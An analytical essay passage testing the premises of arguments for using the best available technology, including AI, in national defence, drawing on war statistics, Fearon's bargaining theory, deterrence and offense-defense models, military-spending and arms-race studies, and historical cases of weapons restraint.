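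Other statisticians have found evidence of a change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) searched the data for dates when the pattern changed, without choosing candidate dates in advance. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, whether or not they adjusted for population, and others in the 1830s and in 1994. Because the 1910 and 1950 changes fall on either side of the world wars, they could mean either that a new era of peace began around 1950 or that an exceptionally violent period ended and the world returned to normal.

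The doubt remains after two further analyses. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in the raw sizes of wars but some evidence that the risk of dying in battle fell from 1947. In *Pi-Change*, Jacobs and Chen (2026) found breaks at 1913 and 1946, which they took as support for the long peace. But they had set their method to favour dates close to 1914 and 1939, so their results add only modest support to those of Fagan and colleagues.

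Hopeful interpretations of recent years have also held up poorly. In 2020, Reiter pointed out that there had been no war between states since 2003, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, and that the world had not gone 17 years without one since before Napoleon. He suggested that the peace Pinker described might have arrived late. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years later.

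The dispute over whether the long peace is real has limited bearing on the premise that wars will continue. Even if the peace is real and permanent, its rate is one large war every 12.8 years, about half the rate from 1823 to 1939. An optimist should therefore still expect several large wars in a lifetime. The dispute does affect how much a state should be willing to spend on preparing for war.

### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

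Statistics on how often states fight do not explain why they fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and money in a war. They would therefore have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence the war produces. Waltz's observation that nothing prevents war does not explain why states fail to reach such an agreement.

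Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. The stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and taking all of it, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 10, whoever won. War is then worth 50 to the stronger side (60 minus 10) and 30 to the weaker (40 minus 10). Both sides should therefore prefer any agreement that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70, since the weaker side would keep more than 30. In general, if *p* is the stronger side's chance of winning, and *a* and *b* are the stronger and weaker sides' losses from fighting as shares of the prize, both do better by settling whenever the stronger side's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, a range equal in width to their combined losses.

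The model assumes that the states can divide the prize, that they do not enjoy gambling, and that the people who decide to fight bear some of the cost of war. The last assumption often fails. If a ruler expects a war to strengthen his hold on power, and values that gain at 15 more than the war would cost him, fighting is worth 75 to him, but his opponent will concede no more than 70. Fearon thinks such motives are important in practice, but he sets them aside to ask whether sensible governments acting for their whole countries could still go to war.

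He finds two main ways they could. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. If the weaker state in the example wrongly believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it will demand at least 60. The stronger state still demands at least 50, and there is only 100 to share. Talking may not help, because a weak state would also claim to be strong.

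Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about it, and revealing Japan's plan would have made it less likely to work. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

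### When power is about to shift

War can also start because a state is unable to promise convincingly that it will keep to a bargain. This is the usual explanation for preventive war, which a state starts now because it fears being weaker later. Preventive war differs from pre-emptive war, in which a state attacks because striking first gives it an advantage.

Now suppose the prize yields 1 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each side 1. The weaker state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today, but its rival is growing, so that chance will fall to 10 per cent after a year.

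- If the weaker state fights now, it has a 40 per cent chance of winning 10, at a cost of 1, so fighting is worth 3.
- If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first year, even if its rival gives up that year's whole yield.
- After that, nine years' yield remains. A war would be worth 0.9 minus 1, or slightly less than nothing, so the weaker state can no longer threaten to fight and its rival can take everything.

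Fighting is therefore worth 3 and waiting at most 1, so the weaker state attacks. Both states would do better under an agreement that let the weaker state keep four-tenths of the yield every year. It would get 4 and its rival 6, compared with 3 and 5 from a war. The rival would gladly sign such an agreement today, but in a year it would have a strong incentive to break it. Anarchy therefore matters in a more specific way than Waltz described, because there is no court that could make the rival comply.

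Small shifts in power need not have this effect. If the weaker state's chance of winning fell only to 35 per cent, its rival could offer it the whole first year's yield, and the weaker state could still defend a worthwhile share afterwards. With these numbers, peace is possible as long as the weaker state's chance does not fall below a third. If war were more destructive, so that each side lost more than 3 by fighting, the weaker state would do better to wait, even with its chance about to fall to 10 per cent.

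The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival. Fearon applies this to 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia might never have invaded, but it could have pressed Austria-Hungary much harder in the Balkans, and it could not have made a believable promise of restraint. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon doubts that it caused the war by itself, because they seem at first to have hoped that Russia would back down.

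A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by limiting its new strength or handing some of its gains to its rival, as European powers did when they compensated one another for new territory. This is a problem for the best-tools argument, because a state that acquires a much better weapon than its rivals becomes the rising power, and the faster it pulls ahead, the more reason they have to act first. Some writers see the same danger in advanced AI.

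Fearon's model does not predict when a particular war will start. He acknowledges that secrecy, bluffing and the lack of a common government are always present, even though most disputes end without fighting. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one crisis ends in war and another does not is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, no given crisis is certain to end in war, but even a careful government cannot rule war out.

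### The risk that the argument needs

The war premise requires only a real risk that another state will attack during the service life of the forces a government is buying, and that risk can be small in any one year. A normal working life for a warship is 40 years. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one attack in that time is about 33 per cent, which few governments would ignore.

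The argument for using the best available tools in national defence depends on the risk of war facing the particular state. Estonia, which borders Russia, can make a strong case from its geography and history, whereas Costa Rica would find it much harder. World totals of conflicts and deaths cannot replace an assessment of a country's neighbours, disputes and allies. A country that relies on allies may also face wars that begin with attacks on other countries.

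Claiming that war is inevitable adds nothing to the case for using the best available tools in national defence, and it may make war more likely. A government that thinks war can be avoided compares fighting with the best bargain it can get, and by Fearon's reasoning the bargain is usually better. If the government is convinced that war will come anyway, it compares fighting now with fighting later, and it has a reason to start the war soon if its rival is growing stronger.

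## Whether stronger forces prevent war

In Fearon's model, a state goes to war when it expects to gain more by fighting than by settling. The deterrence premise is that stronger forces change this comparison enough to dissuade potential attackers. The premise could fail if attackers misjudge the defender's strength or doubt its willingness to fight, or if other states respond to the new forces by arming themselves or attacking early.

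### What an attacker has to believe

Deterrence by denial lowers an attacker's chance of success, and deterrence by punishment increases the harm it would suffer in return. Minefields and air defences mainly serve denial, while missiles aimed at distant cities serve punishment. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling concentrated on punishment and argued that the power to hurt achieves most when a state keeps it in reserve. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder asked how a government should balance deterring an attack against resisting one that comes anyway. The same forces may not do both well, because a weapon that deters an attacker may do little to limit damage once war has begun.

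Suppose an attacker values a prize at 100 and expects a war to cost it 30, whether it wins or loses. If *p* is its chance of winning, attacking is worth 100*p* − 30, so it attacks if its chance exceeds 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, attacking is worth 10. If the defender buys better air defences that cut the chance to 25 per cent, attacking is worth −5, so the attacker does not attack. The defender could also deter the attack by punishment, which would leave the chance at 40 per cent but raise the attacker's costs above 40.

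An improvement deters an attacker only if it pushes the attacker's chance of success below the threshold. Cutting that chance from 90 to 40 per cent deters nobody in this example, although it is a much larger improvement than cutting it from 40 to 25. It would still help the defender once the war began.

Deterrence requires the defender to have the capability and the will to use it, and the attacker to know about both. In the example, an attacker that has never heard of the new air defences still thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so it attacks and probably loses. Partial knowledge may not be enough. If the attacker thinks the air defences are as likely to work as not, it puts its chance at 32.5 per cent and still attacks. It is deterred only if it is more than two-thirds sure that they work.

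The defender's will matters most when it relies on the threat of punishment to deter an attack. Suppose the attacker still has a 40 per cent chance of success, and the defender threatens a retaliation that would add 20 to the attacker's losses. The threat works only if the attacker thinks the defender is more likely than not to carry it out. Deterrence by denial seldom raises this doubt, because a state under invasion will usually fight. The doubt is greatest when a state promises to retaliate on behalf of an ally and would expose its own cities by doing so. America's nuclear promise to its European allies had this problem. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* covers the alliance's strategy.

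The attacker's motives can matter as much as the defender's forces. If the attacker in the example valued the prize at 150, a 25 per cent chance of winning would be enough to tempt it. In a talk summarised in NSI's *What Deters and Why* (2018), Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, named 12 factors that decide whether deterrence succeeds. He grouped them under the aggressor's motivation, the clarity of the defender's demands and threats, and whether the aggressor finds the threats credible. He recommended a stance firm enough to rule out opportunistic attacks but flexible enough to address the aggressor's vital interests. In the example, an attacker with a 40 per cent chance of winning would also choose not to attack if a settlement gave it anything worth more than 10. Better weapons are therefore only one way to deter an attack, and they are sometimes an expensive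 way to do it.

### Deterring with software

Unlike tanks and nuclear weapons, much military software is not both easy to demonstrate and hard to counter. A government can show a tank at a parade and still use it the next day. It can prove that a nuclear weapon works by testing one, without revealing the design, and a city that learns of the test is no better able to survive an explosion.

Some weapons are hard to use as a deterrent because revealing them helps the enemy defend against them. The clearest case is an attack that relies on a zero day, a software flaw that the program's makers and users don't know about. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, used four such flaws in Microsoft Windows. If the attackers had shown Iran these flaws as a warning, Iranian engineers could have looked for ways to close them. A state with a stock of zero days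 can therefore keep them secret, in which case those particular flaws deter nobody, or reveal them and lose them. Japan had the same problem with its plan for war against Russia in 1904.

States can partly get around this by threatening in general terms and relying on a reputation from past operations, or by sacrificing their use of one flaw to suggest that they know of many more. Both leave the rival unsure what the state can do now, and a weak state can also hint at secret weapons. A defender can invite outside experts to attack its networks and publish the results, but an attacker may suspect that the defender chose an easy test.

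General-purpose AI models are less secret than zero days. When an army uses a version of a model that is also on public sale, foreign officials can try the public version and get a fair idea of what it can do. They may also conclude they could buy or build something similar. They learn much less about how well the army has connected the model to its own data, weapons and staff. Public use of an AI system in a war would be stronger evidence, but it would give the enemy a chance to study the system and adapt.

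These difficulties weaken Palantir's prediction that an age of deterrence built on AI will follow the atomic age. AI may well help a state win battles, even if its advantage is secret. But to prevent a war, AI has to affect something the attacker can observe in advance, such as how many drones the country can launch or how quickly it can repair its power grid after an attack.

### The security dilemma

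New weapons can also frighten states that had no intention of attacking. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that householders can bar their windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but a state can seldom protect itself without making others less safe, even if it wants only to keep what it has.

Jervis's best example is the British navy, which Britain needed to protect its shipping. But any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was meant for use against Britain, but thought the British overlooked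 that their own navy already held Germany's colonies and trade hostage.

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis combined these conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous world: states that want only safety arm and behave like aggressors | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often all be fairly safe |
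| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, and the aggressor's weapons give warning | The safest world: peaceful states buy only defences, and attacks tend to fail |

Whether an arms race stops depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose one unit of defensive spending offsets two units of attacking forces. If one state adds 100 units, its rival needs only 50 to be as safe as before, the first state then needs only 25, and the additions eventually total 200. If each side instead needs 1.5 units to offset each unit the other adds, the responses grow to 150, 225 and 337.5, and only budgets limit them.

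An advantage for attack also makes crises more dangerous, because the side that moves first may win. In 1914, European leaders believed that whoever struck first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and win quickly with few losses. Trenches and machine guns in fact gave the defence an enormous advantage, but the leaders acted on what they believed. The navies, by contrast, knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it very hard to attack an enemy fleet in port, so each began the war by preparing to defend itself.

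Jervis's history also shows the danger of restraint. After 1918, Britain and France expected the defence to dominate again, so they kept a relaxed military posture that posed little danger to Germany. All three countries could have felt safe if Germany had been content, but Hitler was not, and his army looked for tactics that would break through fixed defences. A government often doesn't know whether restraint will reassure a frightened rival or help an ambitious one.

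Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that offensive realists such as Mearsheimer think it hopeless to signal peaceful aims through the choice of forces, because an aggressor has good reason to disguise its aims. This objection is strongest for forces that can easily switch between defence and attack. A country that has spent its budget on coastal minefields cannot quickly use them to invade, whereas a country with a million drones can use them for either purpose.

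AI mostly belongs in the upper row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can't be distinguished. The same model can find flaws in a country's own software or in a rival's, and the same image-recognition program can guide an interceptor or a bomber. So a foreign government that hears of a large new military AI programme can't tell from the technology whether to worry.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

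It is harder to say whether AI makes attacking easier. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, objected that many writers treat this ratio as fixed for a given technology, when it may change as both sides spend more.

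The analysis starts with a simple model of an invasion across a border with ten crossing points, each with room for at most 10,000 soldiers from each army. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops and loses two soldiers for each defender it meets.

- With 10,000 soldiers on each side, the defender has 1,000 at each crossing. The attacker sends its whole army to one of them, and 8,000 soldiers get through.
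- With 20,000 on each side, the attacker fills two crossings, and 12,000 get through.
- With 50,000 on each side, the attacker fills five crossings and meets 5,000 defenders at each. Nobody gets through.

When both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it has more troops to send through gaps in the defender's lines. With further growth, the defender benefits because it has enough troops to close those gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrated this with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies succeeded partly because they deceived the Germans about where they would land, forcing them to spread out their troops. If both armies had been far larger, the Germans might have defended every plausible beach.

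Software flaws follow a similar pattern in the model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds 20, the attacker can expect 16 usable flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 80, the number falls back to 16, and if both find all 100, it is zero. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help attackers until each side can find half of them, and help defenders after that.

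The pattern depends on assumptions that real software does not fully meet. The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add all the time, and it counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although a hospital that fails to install the repair remains open to attack. However, if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automation uncertain, but were more confident that defenders would gain in the long run if their tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

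Missiles are a likely exception. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, on average two missiles get through out of 10, and 20 get through out of 100. Adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in one another's way if the defender tried to fill the sky with them. Drones that hover and coordinate might eventually form a barrier, but Garfinkel and Dafoe thought larger swarms would probably help attackers at first.

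*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies their cyber result to AI and adds that it holds only if organisations invest in defence. The leading technology companies probably will, but an attacker can look for those that won't. A country's cyber defences therefore depend partly on hospitals, councils and small firms that no defence ministry controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that AI developed for defence can speed up attacks, and that its effects on the balance between attack and defence are sometimes unpredictable.

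Whether attack or defence has the advantage overall may not matter much. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean the likelihood of attack, the amount of damage or the ease of an operation, and argues that it is more useful to shift the balance towards defence, whatever it is now. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a greater advantage for attack is not always worse. In its model, states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to keep the peace and any wars are also large. When attack is very easy, wars are more likely but shorter and smaller.

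Two rivals may both acquire better tools and both become easier to attack, at least for a time. A defender can then have the most capable forces in its history and still deter attack less well than before. Advocates of the best-tools argument usually compare a state that has the new technology with one that lacks it, and less often compare a world in which both rivals have it with one in which neither does.

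### What the spending data show

Theory doesn't settle whether stronger forces bring peace, so economists and political scientists have looked to the historical record. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years. They counted a country as in conflict in any year when it was a party to fighting that involved at least one government and killed at least 25 people in battle. They then compared each country's years of higher military spending with its years of lower spending, after removing changes that affected the whole world.

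They found that a rise in spending did not make conflict significantly more or less likely in the same year or in the next two or three. But a 12 per cent rise, the average size of a year-to-year change, went with about 2 per cent less conflict ten years later, and the difference lasted for at least 20 years.

That 2 per cent decline amounts to about half a percentage point, because countries in the data were in conflict in 26 per cent of years. Benmelech and Monteiro also estimated that raising spending by 12 per cent every year for ten years would reduce conflict by 8.3 per cent. Such an increase would more than triple a military budget, and conflict would fall from about 26 per cent of years to about 24.

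These estimates may understate the benefit because of reverse causation. Governments that expect a war buy weapons, so high spending and war can appear together in the data even if the weapons made war less likely. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore treat their figures as upper limits on the harm that spending does. Their argument is reasonable, but the bias could also run the other way. Governments spend heavily during crises, and many crises would be over ten years later whatever anyone spent, so high spending could be followed by peace that it did not cause.

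The same 12 per cent rise went with 3.6 per cent less conflict in democracies and 0.84 per cent more in autocracies, though the researchers regard the second figure as little or no effect. They suggest that democracies rarely start wars of aggression, so their new weapons mostly deter, while an autocracy may be arming to attack. But "democracy" here means a country in the upper half of that year's scores on an index from 0 to 1, and the median across the data set is only 0.21, so many of these countries were not very democratic. The researchers also found the decline only in countries with low corruption, so it may have more to do with competent government than with elections.

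Advocates usually have wars between states in mind, and the evidence on those is weaker. In the data on single countries, higher spending had no discernible effect on such wars, and the decline was entirely in conflicts with rebels and other armed groups. Spending may not deter states, or there may have been too few cases to show an effect, since only 3 per cent of the observations involved a conflict between states.

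Benmelech and Monteiro also studied pairs of countries that had been in conflict at least once. They again found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two. They found an effect only when they also counted indirect conflict, in which one country backs the other's enemies or fights somebody the other backs. With indirect conflict included, an 11 per cent rise in the pair's combined spending was associated with about 5 per cent less conflict ten years later. But such pairs were in conflict in only 2 per cent of years, so the decline is about a tenth of a percentage point, and the data contained at most 61 conflicts.

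The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that spending may deter wars between states better than it deters civil wars. They added the two countries' spending together, so a pair in which both arm equally looks the same as a pair in which only one arms. The deterrence premise is about how strong one state appears to another, which a combined total cannot isolate.

The result also depends on the period studied. When Benmelech and Monteiro used only the data up to a given year, higher military spending was associated with more conflict in the short run for every end date until 1997. The association faded as they added later decades, when most fighting was within states. A government that expects a new rivalry between great powers might therefore learn more from the Cold War than from the average of all 75 years, and the Cold War data give less support to the idea that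 stronger forces prevent war.

Spending had clearer effects on how states fared in war. When the combined spending of all the countries in a conflict was 12 per cent higher, annual battle deaths were 1.8 per cent higher, or about 22 more. A country that spent 12 per cent more lost 3.4 per cent fewer of its own people in battle, although the researchers warn that their method may exaggerate this benefit. Its chance of winning rose by only about 0.5 per cent. Deadlier wars were only slightly rarer, although simple deterrence theory predicts that they would be much rarer. The researchers think this is because conflicts tend to continue from one year to the next, regardless of the losses.

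### Arms races and war

Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether arms races lead to war. They usually take disputes in which states threatened or used force, and compare how often those disputes became wars when the two states had been in an arms race and when they had not. Michael Wallace began the modern debate in 1979 when he reported a very strong link between arms races and war. Paul Diehl challenged his result in 1983, and Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by combining different researchers' measures and sets of disputes. The last row of the table uses newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, with a war defined as at least 1,000 deaths.

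| Data | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's figure of 82 per cent is almost certainly too high. Diehl could not reproduce his measure of arms races, which also seems to have counted cases in which only one side was arming. Most of Wallace's wars came from the two world wars, which he split into separate pairs of countries. The Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, for example, counted as a new case although the Second World War had begun years earlier. When one war supplies many of the cases, a single coincidence between arming and war can look like a regular pattern.

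Diehl's difference, 23 per cent against 12, could easily be chance, since it depends on three wars after arms races. Sample had more cases and found a positive link with every measure and every set of disputes she tried, even after she removed the controversial pairs from the world wars. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful involved countries that were at war with each other within five years. The newer data give almost the same result as hers. Disputes after an arms race were two and a half to three and a half times as likely as other disputes to become wars.

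Even so, in all of these data sets except Wallace's, most disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. In the newer data, 180 of the 200 wars began without an arms race.

The higher rate of war after arms races doesn't prove that the races caused the wars, because hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose 30 per cent of 100 disputes between bitter enemies become wars, as do 5 per cent of 200 disputes between other states, and arms races don't affect either rate. If half the disputes between enemies follow a race but only 20 of the others do, then 16 of the 70 disputes after a race become wars, or 23 per cent, compared with 24 of the 230 without a race, or 10 per cent. This looks much like the real data, even though races in the example have no effect. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers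 should find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious, and should account for other causes at the same time.

Studying only disputes creates a different problem, because deterrence has already failed by the time a dispute begins. Suppose that 100 pairs of states in arms races have ten disputes, three of which become wars, while 100 pairs not in races have 50 disputes, five of which become wars. Disputes between states in races are three times as likely to escalate (30 per cent compared with 10 per cent), but these pairs have fewer wars because the races prevent most disputes from starting. A researcher who looked only at disputes would wrongly conclude that the races made war more likely.

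Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, addressed this problem by identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. This let them test whether races prevented disputes, as well as whether disputes after a race became wars. They found that rivals in arms races had more disputes and more wars. They also used a selection model, a statistical method that estimates the outbreak of disputes and their escalation as separate but connected steps, and still found no sign that races deterred.

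The study of rival states by Gibler and colleagues is the best evidence against the idea that mutual arming keeps the peace. They compared rivals with other rivals, which reduced the differences in hostility between the states but did not eliminate them. The same two rivals may be much more hostile in one decade than in another, and may arm for that reason. It is therefore safer to conclude that arms races have not prevented war than that they have caused it.

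These findings concern arms races, a narrower situation than the deterrence premise covers. Both sides build up in an arms race, so they may end up evenly matched. The studies provide little evidence on how often arming brings peace when a state's rival does not arm too. But advocates of the best-tools argument also hold that rivals will build whatever the state builds. If the advocates are right, a mutual build-up is the likely outcome.

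### From budgets to better technology

Researchers on deterrence have mostly measured military strength by money, soldiers and ships, which are imperfect measures of the quality of weapons. A defence budget also pays for pensions, fuel and barracks, so a country can spend more without acquiring any new technology. It can also acquire important technology without a visible change in spending. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with Anthropic and three other AI companies, for example, would be a very small share of the American defence budget.

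Garfinkel and Dafoe's account of how technology affects conflict suggests that the spending studies leave out much. Technology can let a state get more forces for its money, which spending figures partly capture. It can also change what a given quantity of forces achieves, as the machine gun did, or create a new form of conflict, as computers did. Budget studies average over these changes. If a new tool makes defence much easier, the small decline in conflict that Benmelech and Monteiro found could greatly understate its value. If the tool makes surprise attacks easier, it could make conflict more likely.

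Rivals can judge a state's military spending much more easily than its software. States publish their budgets, or at least struggle to hide large ones, and foreign officials can count ships and barracks. An increase in spending may therefore deter rivals more than an equally useful improvement in software.

The arms-race studies apply somewhat better to AI, because they examine how rivals react to each other, which does not depend on any particular weapon. But a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch, so a rival knew roughly how far behind it was. A government that cannot observe a competitor's AI programme may assume the worst and build more than it needs, or miss a real danger until it is too late to respond.

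## Whether rivals will build it anyway

The premise that rivals will build the technology anyway combines three claims that advocates seldom separate: that a rival is building it, that the rival would do so even if the state held back, and that holding back would therefore only harm the state. Spies and satellites can provide evidence of what a rival is building. It is harder to know how the rival would respond to restraint, because the state has usually not tried it. Even if the rival would build the weapon regardless, the state may lose little by holding back if the weapon is not very useful. Companies make a similar argument when they say that another firm will supply whatever they refuse to.

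### Two games

Suppose that states A and B each decide whether to field a new weapon. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher numbers are better. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state most wants to be the only one with the weapon.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A fields** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

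If B restrains, A gets 3 by fielding the weapon and 2 by restraining. If B fields it, A gets 1 by fielding and 0 by restraining. Fielding is better for A in both cases, so A doesn't need to know B's plans. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 2. In this game the rival premise is correct, because a state that holds back alone only loses by it.

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. In an arms race of this kind, each state would most prefer that neither have the weapon, perhaps because it is expensive or dangerous to its owner.

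| Stag hunt | B restrains | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fields** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in that the 2s and 3s are swapped, but A's best choice now depends on B's. If *q* is the chance that B chooses restraint, A can expect 3*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from fielding. Restraint is therefore better if *q* is more than one half. If A is 60 per cent sure that B will choose restraint, the expected values are 1.8 for restraint and 1.6 for fielding. At 40 per cent, they are 1.2 and 1.4.

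The threshold depends on how badly a state would fare without the weapon. If holding back alone meant losing a war, with a payoff of −5 instead of 0, A would need to be about 86 per cent sure that B would also hold back. At the other extreme, a weapon may be worth so little that a state does better without it whatever its rival does.

In a stag hunt, saying that the rival will build the weapon anyway can help make it true. If A's officials say so often enough, B will conclude that A intends to build, and B's best choice will then be to build too. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk makes no difference because both sides were going to build anyway.

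Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two states can restrain themselves if they can respond to each other over time. Suppose they agree not to field a weapon, and the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma apply every year. Over ten years, each state gets 20 if both keep the agreement. If one cheats, and its rival finds out after a year and fields the weapon too, the cheater gets 3 in the first year and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. If it can hide its cheating for six years, it gets 22. An agreement can therefore survive between states that would each like to cheat, as long as they would catch each other fairly quickly.

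### The German bomb and the missile gap

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Allied project and arrived at Los Alamos in 1944. He believed that Hitler would use a bomb unless the Allies could threaten to retaliate with one.

The German army had concluded by 1942 that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. German physicists continued with a small reactor project but never achieved a sustained chain reaction. Late in 1944, Rotblat learned from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, that the Germans had given up, and he left Los Alamos at Christmas. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled asking other scientists why they stayed. Most said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and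 some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when wrongly dismissing it could have been catastrophic. But the project continued after the reason for starting it had disappeared, and the United States tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. The project also helped the Soviet Union, which obtained the design through spies at Los Alamos and tested a close copy in 1949. Toby Ord, whose study Hatz reviews, concluded from this spying that rivals of an advanced AI project would stay close behind it even if it were as secret as Los Alamos.

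In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap". The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, analysts had concluded from satellite photographs that the true number was between 10 and 25. Later evidence suggests that it was about four, far fewer than the United States had.

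American officials had been wrong about what the Soviet Union was building in 1960, but the United States went on to deploy more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles anyway. In a 1967 speech the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. By 1970 the Soviet Union had the larger force. The American lead was surely one reason its leaders built it, though they had others, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

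### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without asking for anything in return. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States could already retaliate against any attack with its nuclear weapons. They also worried that an American programme would teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. By this reasoning, the United States was better off without biological weapons even if the Soviet Union kept building them.

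The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. The convention had no inspections. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

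People who say that rivals will build a weapon anyway were right about the Soviet Union. But Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had kept a secret biological weapons programme too. Nobody could inspect American laboratories either, so Nixon's decision to give up these weapons did little to reassure them.

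The United States seems to have lost little by giving up biological weapons. It kept its nuclear deterrent and continued to research vaccines and other defences, and a germ stockpile of its own would not have protected anyone from a Soviet attack. But no war tested this judgement, and it applies only to a state that had a better weapon for the same purpose.

The ban on blinding lasers has lasted much better. In the mid-1990s the US Army was close to buying a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes as well as optical sensors, and the Chinese company Norinco was advertising one that could injure eyes at two to three kilometres. In October 1995 states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, although China was already selling such a weapon, which would have made it easy to argue that it would build them anyway. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser that month,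 and Norinco reportedly made only about two dozen of its own. No army is known to have adopted such weapons on any scale.

The ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either, so verification cannot explain why it held. These weapons offered armies little that they couldn't already get from bullets and smoke, and the ban still let them use lasers for range-finding and for attacking sensors. The prospect of many young veterans left blind also horrified the public and many officers.

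### What made restraint last

In these cases, a weapon's military value mattered most. When states had a good substitute for a weapon, they gave it up easily, and a ban without inspections was enough. Such a ban did not stop a government that valued the weapon highly, as the Soviet leadership valued biological weapons.

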